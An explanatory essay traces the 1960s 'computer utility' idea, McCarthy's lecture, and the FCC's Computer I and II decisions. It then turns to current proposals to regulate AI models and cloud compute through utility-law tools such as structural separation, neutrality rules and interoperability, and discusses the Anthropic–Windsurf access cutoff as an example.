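# The 1960s computer utility and proposals to regulate AI as a public utility

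## What the computer utility was, and what a public utility is

The computer utility was a 1960s idea for selling computing much as companies sold electricity or telephone service. Many subscribers would share one large computer over communication lines and pay for what they used. The best-known version came from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier. In a 1961 lecture for the centennial of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy said computing "may someday be organized as a public utility just as the telephone system is" (quoted in Garfinkel, *The Cloud Imperative*, 2011). In March 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told an infrastructure summit that he expected OpenAI to sell intelligence much as utilities sell power and water, with customers paying for it "on a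 meter" (Dellinger, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, 2026).

"Utility" can mean a way of selling, in which a central supplier connects to each customer and charges by use. It can also mean a way of regulating, in which the law determines whom the supplier must serve and often what it can charge. Either can exist without the other. Gas stations meter their product but set their own prices, while many British homes have no water meter even though a regulator controls the water company's charges. Altman's remark about a meter uses the selling sense. AI companies already charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or produces, and the remark doesn't specify who would set the price of a token. Altman also hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which seems at odds with metering it. The meter remark doesn't support Dellinger's reading of it as a tacit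 admission that government would have to subsidize the industry.

### Time-sharing and the idle machine

Time-sharing made the idea plausible in 1961. The technique switches one computer among many users so fast that each seems to have it alone. Large computers were very expensive, and a person working at one spent most of the session thinking about what the machine had just done, as McCarthy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). One working session recorded in Fano's *The MAC System* (1964), a progress report on MIT's time-sharing project, lasted 63 minutes and used 1.3 minutes of computer time, or about 2 percent. In 1967, the economist Manley Irwin put a single user's typical use below 10 percent.

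Computer centers already used batch processing to keep their machines busy. Operators collected jobs and ran them one after another, which left people waiting hours or days for their output. In a 1959 memorandum, McCarthy argued that to respond quickly at an affordable cost, the computer had to serve other customers while one customer was reacting to a result. The British mathematician Christopher Strachey reached the idea independently and gave the first public paper on it that same year, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. A team under Fernando Corbató demonstrated a working system at MIT in November 1961.

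In MIT's system, a supervisory program stayed in the computer's memory at all times. It ran one user's program briefly, copied that program out to a magnetic drum when memory had to be freed, and copied in the next. The copying was pure overhead. In the session Fano recorded, one command took 0.8 seconds of computing and 3.6 seconds of copying, though most of the others had less overhead. From early on, the system also metered each person's use of computer time.

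Sharing a computer lowered the cost to each user. Suppose a machine costs $300 an hour and each user needs its processor for 6 minutes of that hour. A user who has the machine alone pays $300, while ten users whose needs fit together perfectly pay $30 each. Actual time-sharing cost more. Fano (1967), in *The Computer Utility and the Community*, wrote that special equipment made MIT's installation roughly 50 percent more expensive than a conventional one, and that terminals and communication made up about 20 percent of the total cost of operation. With those figures, the installation in the example would cost $450 an hour and the whole service $562.50, or about $56 per user.

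That $56 is less than a fifth of the cost of a private machine, but nearly twice the $30 that each user would owe in a full batch queue. Compared with batch processing, time-sharing spent more on the machine to save people's time. The figure also holds only if copying wastes no processor time. Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, warned that overhead could push actual costs to several times the naive figure. If copying took half the processor's time, only five users would fit and each would pay about $112. By 1967 Fano could report that MIT's processor ran about as efficiently as one in a batch installation while serving up to 30 people at once and answering most small requests within a few seconds.

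### McCarthy's lecture and Parkhill's book

McCarthy's lecture was one of a series on computers and management, which Greenberger published as *Management and the computer of the future* (1962). In the passage that Garfinkel quotes, each subscriber pays only for the capacity used but has access to all the programming languages of a very large system. A small customer would therefore be much better off sharing a large computer than having a small one to itself. McCarthy added that some subscribers might offer services to others.

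Fano described the lecture's views as largely the consensus of a committee on MIT's computing needs. He summarized the lecture's last section as a proposal for a community utility that would supply computer power to each customer where, when and in the amount needed. He compared computers with early steam engines, which produced far more power than any animal, though nobody could divide that power among individuals until electrical distribution arrived. In his comparison, the computer of 1964 was still at the steam-engine stage. *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blog post by a reader of the printed lecture, puts the cost of a shared machine with a hundred or so terminals at about $6 million, or some $60,000 a terminal.

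The comparison to electricity is weakest in the clause about subscribers serving one another, which did happen at MIT. Fano reported that by 1967 users had written more than half of the system's hundred or so public commands. But they wrote them for roughly the same reasons that people write technical papers, so this is better evidence that users would share their work than that they would sell it.

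McCarthy was probably describing a form of business rather than proposing regulation. There is no regulator, controlled price or duty to serve in the quoted passage, which ends with the prospect of "a new and important industry". The comparison with the telephone system does bring regulation to mind, since American telephone service in 1961 was close to a monopoly and public commissions controlled its rates.

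McCarthy later took a similar view. In a paper for a 1970 conference, McCarthy (1972) said one attraction of time-sharing service was that it "is not a natural monopoly", because communication was cheap enough for competing service bureaus to sell across the whole United States. The paper calls for laws and regulations to prevent monopoly and secure competition. McCarthy worried that one company might have exclusive possession of important programs or files. The paper proposes separating the ownership of programs from the ownership of the bureaus that ran them, and making systems compatible enough that a program's owner could offer it on several machines.

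Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, wrote a book on the subject, *The challenge of the computer utility* (1966). History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* says the book describes a service that customers reach online, that expands and contracts with their needs, and that gives them the illusion of infinite supply. Parkhill also compared the service with the electricity industry and considered public, private, government and community forms of it. If those labels meant what they now mean in cloud computing, a "public" utility sells to any paying customer and a "private" one serves a single organization. These descriptions concern how the service is supplied and do not settle what Parkhill wanted from regulators.

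### Would the utility be a monopoly?

Others had the regulatory sense in mind, and one of them spoke before McCarthy did. Mann (1959), in *Computer Power*, a talk to managers by an executive of the electronics firm Philco, suggested that the computer business was moving from free competition toward regulation. Mann listed fourteen resemblances to existing public utilities. The strong ones include that a large share of costs was fixed, that demand came in peaks that left capacity idle at other times, and that more powerful machines made each unit of computing cheaper. Others are weak, such as the practice of renting out equipment, or the public's growing duty not to crumple punched cards. Mann ended by asking whether computing would turn out to be a natural monopoly.

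Greenberger considered that question in 1964 and could not decide it. Greenberger thought electric companies were public utilities mainly because their equipment was very expensive and competing networks of wires would have been wasteful. An "information utility" would also need expensive equipment, because computation can't be stored and capacity must therefore cover peak demand. It would avoid duplicate wiring by using existing telephone lines. But it would also need an enormous investment in programs, which rival firms might wastefully duplicate, and Greenberger thought this might decide the matter in favor of a regulated monopoly. The argument against a monopoly was that competition stimulates imagination and hard work. Greenberger expected one or two giant firms to dominate even without regulation.

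The same article qualifies the electrical analogy. Electricity is a uniform product that flows one way, whereas a user directs a computation as it runs. Electrical appliances have their functions built in, while the general-purpose computer does nearly everything itself.

Fano leaned further toward competition. He thought computer utilities could interconnect, much as banks already cleared one another's checks without merging, so customers could reach every bank and store they dealt with without one big system. He divided the industry into four functions: making the machines, carrying the messages, operating the computers, and publishing programs for a royalty. He noted that people had given very little thought to whether the public interest called for competition in each of them.

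By then the idea had spread well beyond MIT. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1967 that within 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as to own a steam-generating plant. Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility* (2016) reprints his prediction that computers would become "a common carrier, a public utility". Drucker treated the two terms as equivalent, but they have different legal meanings.

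### The legal terms

A **public utility** is a business that supplies an essential service under special legal duties, such as serving all comers at reasonable rates. These duties make it "public" even if it is privately owned, as the American Telephone and Telegraph Company was. Greenberger treated the two as alternatives when he asked whether the information utility would be a public utility or privately owned. A **public option** is a separate idea, a government-provided service that customers can choose alongside private ones.

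*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer by a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes the test for a public utility as one of family resemblance, in which businesses qualify by sharing typical features rather than by meeting a fixed list of criteria. A typical utility provides an input to many other activities, more often a service than a good. This gives the seller power, partly because a customer who got a low price for a service such as a train journey cannot resell it to one who was charged more. Competition is usually limited too. There may be room for only one or a few efficient firms, the service may gain value as more people join it, or switching to a rival may cost too much. American law has treated railroads, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths as public utilities. This range matters for McCarthy's 1970 argument, because showing that a service is not a natural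 monopoly removes only one of the grounds for utility rules.

A **common carrier** is a business, such as a railroad or a telephone company, that must carry traffic for any customer on equal terms. It does not have to be a monopoly.

A **natural monopoly** is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year to maintain, however many people use it, and each of a million customers adds $50 a year. One firm can serve them all for $150 million, or $150 per customer. Two firms, each with its own network and half the customers, would spend a total of $250 million, or $250 per customer. Competition here raises the cost of the service, but a single unregulated firm can charge far more than $150.

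A **nondiscrimination rule** requires a firm to give similarly situated customers the same access, price and quality. Some proposals call this "neutrality". The firm may still charge large and small buyers different prices if their situations differ, and much of the litigation under such rules is about whether they do.

**Structural separation** is a ban on owning both an essential service and businesses that depend on it, or a duty to run them as separate companies. A nondiscrimination rule only forbids a firm to favor its own subsidiary, while separation removes the motive to do so but gives up any savings from running the two together. McCarthy's plan to split programs from service bureaus was a version of structural separation.

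**Rate regulation** is a public authority's control of prices, usually set to cover costs plus a permitted return on investment. The standard formula is:

*permitted revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted return × undepreciated investment)*

Depreciation is the part of the original investment that customers repay in a given year, and undepreciated investment is what they have yet to repay. For example, a data center might cost $1 billion, with operating costs of $300 million a year, a five-year life and a permitted return of 8 percent. In the first year the owner may collect $300 million for operating costs, $200 million for depreciation and $80 million as the return, for a total of $580 million. In the second year the undepreciated investment is $800 million, so the return falls to $64 million and the total to $564 million. The regulator divides the total by expected sales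 to set a price.

The result depends heavily on the assumed life of the equipment. If the regulator assumes ten years, first-year revenue falls to $480 million and customers pay less. But if the machines are obsolete after five years, the owner still has to recover $500 million on them.

Anyone applying these ideas to AI has to say which business is the utility. A **foundation model** is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. **Compute** means the chips and data centers used to train and run such models, which developers often rent as cloud computing. The industry has four layers: companies that design and make chips, cloud companies that rent out compute, developers that train models, and firms that build applications on top of them. Some companies work in several layers.

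## The first dispute: should the computer utility be regulated?

On November 9, 1966, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened a public inquiry into computers. The FCC controlled the rates and terms of service of interstate telephone and telegraph companies, which were common carriers. Computer companies had no such regulator. Time-sharing depended on both industries, because subscribers reached the computer over a carrier's lines. Carriers were also starting to use computers to route messages, so the two businesses were getting harder to tell apart.

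Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, had shortly before given a speech arguing that the commission had the duty and the authority to change old policies as technology advanced. He later recalled that he wanted a formal proceeding because "we sensed enough ferment", according to History of Computer Communications. In its notice, the commission asked how far the two industries depended on each other and whether that dependence called for regulation, but it did not propose to regulate computing.

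### What was at stake

The FCC already knew of one dispute. The Bunker-Ramo Corporation sold stock quotations to brokers, who queried its central computer over leased lines. When it planned a version that would also let brokers' offices send messages to one another through the computer, the carriers refused to supply the circuits. They considered passing messages between customers a carrier's business, while Bunker-Ramo saw it as one more feature of a computer service, and technically a small one, since a computer already connected to every office could store a message from one and send it on to another. A carrier could thus limit what a potential competitor's computer did by refusing to supply circuits.

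Two antitrust settlements from 1956 made the question of regulation more important. In one, AT&T agreed to limit its business to regulated communications service and activities incidental to it. In the other, IBM, the dominant computer maker, agreed to run its service bureau, which processed customers' data for a fee, as an independent subsidiary.

Under the AT&T settlement, the company could not enter the computer utility business if the FCC treated it as unregulated data processing, but probably could if the FCC regulated it as communications. A computer company that feared competition from AT&T therefore had a good reason to oppose utility regulation, whatever it thought about natural monopoly.

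IBM's position was no clearer. Manley Irwin, the economist, was then working at the FCC and took part in the inquiry. He asked whether IBM's time-sharing counted as selling computer time over telephone lines, which IBM could do itself, or as processing customers' data, which belonged in the subsidiary. By 1966 both IBM and the subsidiary had national systems of time-shared computer centers, and Irwin suspected that IBM was preparing for either answer.

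Some carriers wanted to run the computer utility themselves. In a plan reprinted in Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965*, the telegraph company Western Union described itself as uniquely qualified to become the nation's information utility. It also warned that giving the role to the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) would raise national concern about "giantism". Western Union had an interest in saying so, but the concern was reasonable, since AT&T already controlled most of the lines that any computer utility would need.

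### Natural monopoly or expensive telephone lines?

Strassburg named a high cost of entry and a high ratio of fixed to variable cost as two marks of a natural monopoly. The first keeps rivals out, and the second lets the largest firm undercut the rest. He left open whether computing had either. A large time-sharing system cost millions of dollars, most of it fixed. But manufacturers commonly rented their machines by the month, so a new firm did not have to raise the full purchase price.

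Irwin expected computing to be sold "in a way somewhat analogous to today's distribution of electricity" within a decade, but did not assume that it would be regulated. In a 1967 law-review article, Irwin weighed competition as an alternative, citing the cost of circuits and the roughly 800 service bureaus already in business. History of Computer Communications puts the bureaus' revenue at $650 million in 1966, growing at 40 percent a year. That averages about $800,000 per bureau, which suggests the market had room for more than one firm. These figures are weaker evidence about the future, because most of the bureaus ran batch jobs and had not yet competed with a large time-shared system.

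Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was more worried about the telephone lines. Baran (1967), in *The Coming Computer Utility*, argued that computation was getting cheaper so fast that communication had become the main limit on sharing a machine. Baran (1968), in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, reported that communication made up more than half of the total cost of some planned systems. The telephone network was designed for voice, but a person at a terminal sends short bursts of data with long gaps between them. Several users could therefore easily have shared one line, but the rules forbade separate companies from pooling their traffic.

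The ban favored large companies. Suppose a leased line between two cities costs $1,000 a month and can carry the traffic of ten terminals. A company with ten terminals in one city can put them all on one line and pay $100 a month per terminal. Ten small companies with one terminal apiece must each lease their own line for $1,000 a month. The large company pays less per terminal because of the ban, not because it runs its computers more efficiently.

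Baran wanted to remove that advantage and let information move freely between systems. He also proposed professional licensing for the people who ran shared computers, to protect the privacy of the data they held. These proposals amount to a good deal of regulation, but none of them controls the price of computing. Baran also thought radio transmission could become a cheap alternative to telephone lines if the FCC relaxed its licensing.

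### Grosch's law and Selwyn's data

The argument for a natural monopoly in computing rested largely on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that Herbert Grosch proposed in the late 1940s:

*computing power = C × (system cost)²*

C is a constant that depends on the state of technology. Suppose a $1 million computer does one unit of work per second. A $2 million computer then does four units, so the cost per unit falls from $1 million to $500,000. A $10 million computer does 100 units at $100,000 each. If the rule held without limit, the cheapest arrangement would be one enormous computer for the whole country.

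Later measurements suggested even larger savings. Kenneth Knight compared machines introduced in the same year and put the exponent at about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, so twice the price bought roughly six to nine times the power. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, cited these results but noted that they use manufacturers' prices, which may not reflect production costs. Selwyn discounted this problem because the market had a fairly large number of suppliers by then. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly, since IBM held about 74 percent of the market in 1967 and could have priced its range to fit the rule.

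Selwyn, a doctoral student at MIT, had also worked on the computer makers' response to the FCC inquiry. The study's first test concerned the costs of running a computer center beyond the machine itself, such as staff, supplies and air conditioning. Using records of 1,039 federal installations, Selwyn estimated how total expenses rose with the rent paid for the equipment:

*ln(total expenses) = 1.9016 + 0.7657 × ln(rent)*

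Under this equation, doubling the rent raises total expenses by about 70 percent. If the doubled rent buys four times the power, as in Grosch's law, the full cost per unit of computing falls to about 43 percent of its former level, compared with 50 percent on rent alone. So the other expenses strengthened the case for large machines. The equation fits almost perfectly, but Selwyn fitted it to averages for eight size classes, which hide how much individual installations differed.

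Most installed computers were small, which was puzzling if large computers were so much cheaper to use. In a second test, Selwyn therefore examined what companies actually bought. Selwyn adapted the survivor technique, which the economist George Stigler had used to infer the efficient size of a firm from the sizes that gained or lost market share over time. Computers changed too fast for comparisons over time, so Selwyn used a single snapshot of nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries.

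Suppose a plant's need for computing grows in proportion to its size. If large computers have no cost advantage, a plant twice as big should have a computer about twice as powerful. If they do, smaller plants will already have bought more computing power than they need, so power will rise less than in proportion to plant size. Selwyn found that a doubling of average plant size was associated with only about 35 percent more computer power, and concluded that companies were acting as if economies of scale were significant.

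This evidence is suggestive, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. A plant with twice the output may not need twice as much payroll processing or accounting, in which case computing power would rise slowly even without economies of scale. Industry structure also explained only about 40 percent of the variation in computer size. The installation records lacked actual rents and expenses, so Selwyn estimated them from the federal data.

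Selwyn also listed reasons why companies might not share a large computer even if sharing was cheaper. Many wanted control of their own machine, both for prestige and to keep their files secure. A program written for one model usually would not run on another. Sharing also added expenses. In one major time-sharing system then under development, the equipment needed for sharing made up more than half of the hardware cost, and the software might cost as much as $6 million.

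Selwyn called the study inconclusive on regulation. An electric generator could serve a city of a million people, so an exclusive franchise made some sense for electricity. Nobody yet knew the most efficient size for a computer, or how quickly the costs of sharing one would rise. The most efficient size was probably at least that of the largest computer then built, but even a very large one would not have settled whether to regulate. If the most efficient machine costs $10 million and national demand is enough to fill 100 of them, 100 firms can each own one.

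Selwyn recommended removing barriers to sharing before anyone designed a regulated utility. Service bureaus could accept more liability for leaked files and late work. Copyright or patents could protect software as a separate product, so customers could run their programs on any of several competing machines. Like Baran, Selwyn wanted the carriers to let customers share lines, and also to let them connect their own equipment.

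### Computer I and Computer II

The FCC issued its final decision, now known as Computer I, on March 18, 1971, by a vote of 4 to 3. It left data processing to competition, without price controls or a duty to serve. The commission continued to regulate communications, including the use of computers to switch messages or circuits. For "hybrid" services that combined data processing and communications, it would decide case by case which function predominated, as the federal appeals court later explained in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). Under that test, Bunker-Ramo's service would probably have escaped regulation as long as brokers used it mainly for quotations. If they came to use it mainly for messages, the same service could have become subject to regulation.

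The commission did restrict the carriers, because it concluded that if they sold data processing without safeguards, they might neglect their telephone and telegraph customers and weaken competition in computing. Its policy of "maximum separation" allowed a carrier to sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, operating staff, equipment and facilities. That company had to lease lines on the same public terms as its competitors, as History of Computer Communications describes.

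The separate accounts matter because rate regulation lets a carrier recover the cost of telephone service, plus a permitted return, from its telephone customers. Suppose a carrier buys a $10 million computer and uses half of it for telephone service and half for data processing. If it assigns $8 million of the cost to the telephone side, the data-processing side has to cover only $2 million. It can then undercut a rival that pays the full cost of its own computer, even if the rival is more efficient. A regulator can look for this cost shifting in shared accounts, but costs are much harder to shift when two companies own separate machines.

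AT&T gained little from the option of a separate company, because the 1956 settlement still barred it from unregulated business. Other telephone companies challenged the rules in court. In 1973 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Mulligan, upheld the separation requirement but struck down some of the related restrictions.

CircleID's *Battling Over Clouds* cites a 1999 law-review article by Steve Bickerstaff, who argued that Computer I left no one able to provide a "computer utility" service. He was roughly right if he meant one firm selling communications lines and computing as a single service, but not if he meant shared computing in general, which service bureaus continued to sell.

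The test for hybrid services did not last. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, describes Computer I as an attempt to separate the computers that ran the network from those at the ends of telephone lines. That line became hard to draw as both kinds took on more tasks. In Computer II (1980), the FCC classified services instead of machines. It kept common-carrier regulation for "basic" services, which only transmit a customer's information, and exempted "enhanced" services, which do more, such as processing the information or letting the customer use stored data. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that later statutory definitions largely follow this distinction.

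Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. This is plausible, because online services could lease lines on published terms without becoming carriers. Those services depended on both regulated lines and unregulated computers, so Computer I is a poor example of government simply staying out of the way.

### Small computers and the return of the meter

By the 1971 decision, the market was already moving away from the forecast. In the late 1960s, General Electric, a leader in time-sharing, had projected that 75 percent of all computers would support it by 1970. *Business Week* expected a $2.5 billion market within five years, up from $20 million in 1968. Then interest rates rose, technology stocks fell in 1969, and many young computer companies closed or sold themselves. In 1970, General Electric agreed to sell most of its computer business to Honeywell. It kept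 its American and Canadian time-sharing operation, which had never made a profit.

Baran had been right about the telephone lines. According to History of Computer Communications, line charges made time-sharing unprofitable beyond about 100 miles. This is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's view in 1970 that communication was cheap enough for service bureaus to compete nationwide. The two views may differ partly because they assume different amounts of sharing, since a line that is too expensive for one terminal can be affordable when thirty share it. The FCC did not generally lift the restrictions on sharing and reselling lines until 1976.

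Meanwhile, minicomputers gave customers a cheaper way to avoid the lines. They were small enough for a single department or laboratory to own, and 91 new companies introduced them between 1968 and 1972. An early one, Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, sold for about $18,000 in 1965, less than a third of what McCarthy's proposed shared machine would have cost per terminal. The PDP-8 was far less powerful but powerful enough for many jobs, and its owner didn't have to pay line charges or share it with strangers.

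Grosch's law also failed. From 1971 manufacturers could put an entire processor on one chip, and chips become very cheap when a factory makes millions of them. Over the next two decades, small machines came to offer more computing per dollar than large ones, which removed the main technical argument for having a few central suppliers. Selwyn's and Knight's data could not have shown this because they covered only machines built before it happened.

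The computer industry became highly concentrated in these years, but the concentration was in manufacturing, so a regulator setting prices for time-sharing would not have addressed it. IBM's share of computer sales was between 69 and 80 percent in every year from 1961 to 1967, and in January 1969 the Justice Department sued it for monopolization. One complaint was that IBM charged a single price for equipment, programming and support, which made it hard for anyone else to sell software. IBM announced separate prices that June but denied that the lawsuits had influenced the decision.

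Metered computing came back once fast internet connections had made distant computers practical to use. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour, at ten cents for a basic one, and the industry called such services the cloud. Werbach (2011) treated them as the new computer utilities. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017) points out that the old name has never been exact, and the cloud resembles the earlier idea more in how customers use it than in how it is engineered. McCarthy's subscribers would have shared one very large computer, whereas a cloud data center holds many thousands of fairly ordinary ones and saves money by buying, powering and running them together and keeping them busy. Renting out computers this way is an enhanced service under the 1980 distinction, so the FCC's common-carrier rules did not apply to it.

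## The case for utility rules for AI models and compute

Supporters of utility rules think that AI models and cloud computing already have most of the features that public utilities tend to share. In the primer that sets out this "family resemblance" test, Sitaraman separates the question of which layers of the AI industry to regulate from the question of which tools of utility law to use on each.

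A law firm's research tool, a coding assistant and a hospital's note-taking software may all run on the same foundation model, which runs on rented compute. Models and compute are therefore inputs to many other activities, and both are usually services, so a software company that rents access to a model can't stockpile it before the terms change. Open-weight models are less like a utility and more like goods, because their developers publish the learned numbers that make the model work so that others can run their own copies. Apart from license terms, the developer has little control over anyone who has already downloaded one.

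According to Sitaraman, legislators wanted utility law to keep prices low, but also to get infrastructure built across the whole country, make service reliable, and prevent favoritism among the businesses that depended on it. A farmer has more reason to invest if the railroad must carry everyone's grain on fair terms. Supporters likewise expect a startup to invest more in an AI application if its supplier can't cut it off.

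### Why supporters want rules in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance will work better than antitrust suits, which come after the harm. The timing matters most for small companies, since a startup that loses access to its main supplier may close long before a court decides the case.

The two law professors think AI can be regulated even though its products change quickly, because the industry's layered structure, with few suppliers at the lower layers, is fairly stable. Their argument is more convincing for the cloud, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all entered by 2010 and still lead, than for models, where the leading seller has changed since 2023.

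Supporters of utility rules also don't expect open models to solve the problem. Anyone running a large open model still needs chips and a data center, and often rents them from a company that sells a competing model. Cloud companies can also compete with open-source products their customers might use, as Amazon did in 2019 when it released a database service built to work like MongoDB, which many of its cloud customers could otherwise have used.

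### What each tool would require

Narechania and Sitaraman put structural separation first among their rules for the cloud. Google, for example, could no longer own both its cloud business and its Gemini models. They cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Separation is easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because a regulator can see who owns a business much more easily than whether that business got faster service.

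Asad Ramzanali, who works at the policy center Sitaraman directs, makes a similar proposal in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026). He calls it a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, the proposal would split AI software development from physical data infrastructure but would not limit commercial agreements. That leaves a large gap, because a separated cloud company could still sign an exclusive contract with one developer.

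A nondiscrimination rule would close some of that gap. Under Narechania and Sitaraman's version, cloud companies would have to serve every customer at uniform, published prices. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to treat customers equally, at least while chips were scarce, and AI developers could face the same duty when they sell access to their models.

Equal prices may not protect a supplier's customers if it also competes with them. Suppose a model developer charges every coding company $8 a month per user for model access, and applies the same charge to its own coding product. Each product sells for $10 and has $3 in other costs, so an independent company loses $1 per user. The developer's product also shows a $1 loss in its accounts. But if supplying the model costs the developer only $2, the developer as a whole earns $5 per user and can wait for its rivals to quit.

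Structural separation would prevent this, and rate regulation would limit it by bringing the $8 closer to cost. The regulator would then have to decide how much of the model's training expense to add to the $2. Narechania and Sitaraman say legislators have sometimes combined rate regulation with equal access, but they don't work out how to price a token or an hour of compute.

Their interoperability rules would make it easier to leave a supplier. Telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they switch, and a common programming interface could similarly let a developer move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting much of it. A more ambitious version would require competitors to use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on the changes to the model but not the data. Every company would then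 benefit from training on the others' user data, but it would lose much of the advantage of having more users itself, which could weaken its incentive to attract them.

### A neutrality rule for models

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, turn the nondiscrimination tool into a sample statute for foundation models. It has three parts.

The first is a general rule modeled on the section of the Communications Act of 1934 that governs telephone companies. A provider may not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or the model versions it offers. The rule also covers customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with.

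The second part bans specific practices. A provider could not favor its affiliates when computing power is short, charge customers for switching models or using several at once, or use private information from a customer's application to compete with it. It also could not bundle a model with a product that isn't needed to supply the model. Read literally, that would stop a company from selling a chatbot and an email service in one subscription, even if it also sold them separately.

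The third part requires providers to publish their prices and discounts, their policies on service quality, and their policies on refusing service.

Providers could still sell different tiers of service. A developer might charge double for faster responses, as long as any similar customer could buy them. A volume discount would probably be allowed too, unless the developer set the threshold so high that only its own application qualified. The rules would forbid a private discount for an affiliate. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal-software startup that uses OpenAI's models and counts OpenAI's startup fund among its investors. OpenAI has a reason to favor Harvey over other legal startups, and as of January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan saw no law preventing it from doing so.

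The proposal has exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctioned customers, legal compliance, and crime, fraud or security threats. The last exception seems to be misdrafted. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity, but the evident aim is to let a provider refuse service to protect against it.

The statute's coverage is also too broad. It applies to anyone who offers a foundation model over interstate communications, and to any company that controls such a provider, regardless of size. Its definition covers any AI component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a small company's spam filter. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Computer I among their precedents, although that decision restricted telephone carriers, not computer companies.

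### Anthropic and Windsurf

Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's direct access to several Claude models within five days.

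Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic had its own coding product, Claude Code, so it stood to gain if Windsurf's customers left.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented the cutoff. They are probably right, but Anthropic could still argue that the sample statute allowed it. Limited capacity is the weaker of its two reasons, because the second part forbids a provider from favoring its partners or its own products when computing power is scarce. If Anthropic was short of capacity, it could have lowered the limits for all similar customers.

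Anthropic could defend its other reason by arguing that a company about to join its chief rival is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The statute doesn't define that phrase or mention customers with ties to a competitor, so a court or regulator would have to decide. Two facts count against Anthropic. The list of exceptions doesn't include competition, and OpenAI had not completed the purchase.

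It never did. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes another coding assistant, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude. A lawsuit takes much longer than five days' notice, so the rule would have helped Windsurf only if someone could have ordered Anthropic to continue service in the meantime. The sample statute leaves enforcement for Congress to work out.

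Some people think such power will not last, because a better model soon replaces the leading one. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolies could still harm application companies, and that a short lead may compound into a lasting one. The first point is sound, and the Windsurf case illustrates it, but the second is a prediction about how AI will develop.

### A blueprint for the cloud

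*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) alleges five market failures in cloud computing. One is concentration, since three companies have about two-thirds of the market. Another is vertical integration, which makes the same company a startup's supplier, investor and competitor. The best evidence on this point comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. It found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve its partner, a big AI developer.

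The third alleged failure comes from the companies' other businesses. Amazon reportedly would not let the HBO Max video service launch on its Fire TV devices unless HBO's owner extended its cloud contract with Amazon. This is an example of tying, but one reported deal isn't enough to establish how common the practice is.

Ramzanali's fourth complaint is about opaque prices, including private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. These discounts can make it hard for a small competitor to win even part of a customer's business. Suppose a company buys cloud services with a list price of $10 million a year and gets 20 percent off for committing to that amount, so it pays $8 million. If it moves work that lists at $2 million to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full $8 million for what remains. The rival would have to do the work for free just to match the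 old bill. The discounts can also have an innocent purpose, since commitments help a cloud company plan its data centers.

The fifth is the cost of switching. Engineers must rewrite software and learn new tools. Cloud companies have also charged "egress fees" to move data out, but no separate fee to bring it in. Some have announced an end to egress fees, but Ramzanali expects this to have limited effect while other obstacles remain, such as Microsoft's licensing terms for using its software on competing clouds.

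The blueprint proposes six remedies. Three are utility rules: structural separation, neutrality, and a duty to make data portable and services interoperable. The other three concern security. Congress would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, restrict foreign adversaries' ownership of American providers, and require providers to verify their customers' identities. The blueprint doesn't include rate regulation, so Ramzanali seems to expect prices to fall once customers can compare and switch providers.

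*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that state utility commissions regulate cloud providers by enforcing published prices, equal treatment and interoperability. It compares today's private cloud discounts to the secret railroad rebates of up to 50 percent that Standard Oil received. It also argues that the cloud suits utility law better than search or social media do, because a supplier can meter computing power and sell the same service to everyone, whereas search results depend on the user.

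That is true of basic computing power, but each large cloud company now sells hundreds of products that use its own interfaces and are far from uniform. State regulation would also be awkward, because a data center in Virginia can serve a customer in Texas, and it isn't clear which state's commission should set the terms.

### Reasonable rates, public options and public ownership

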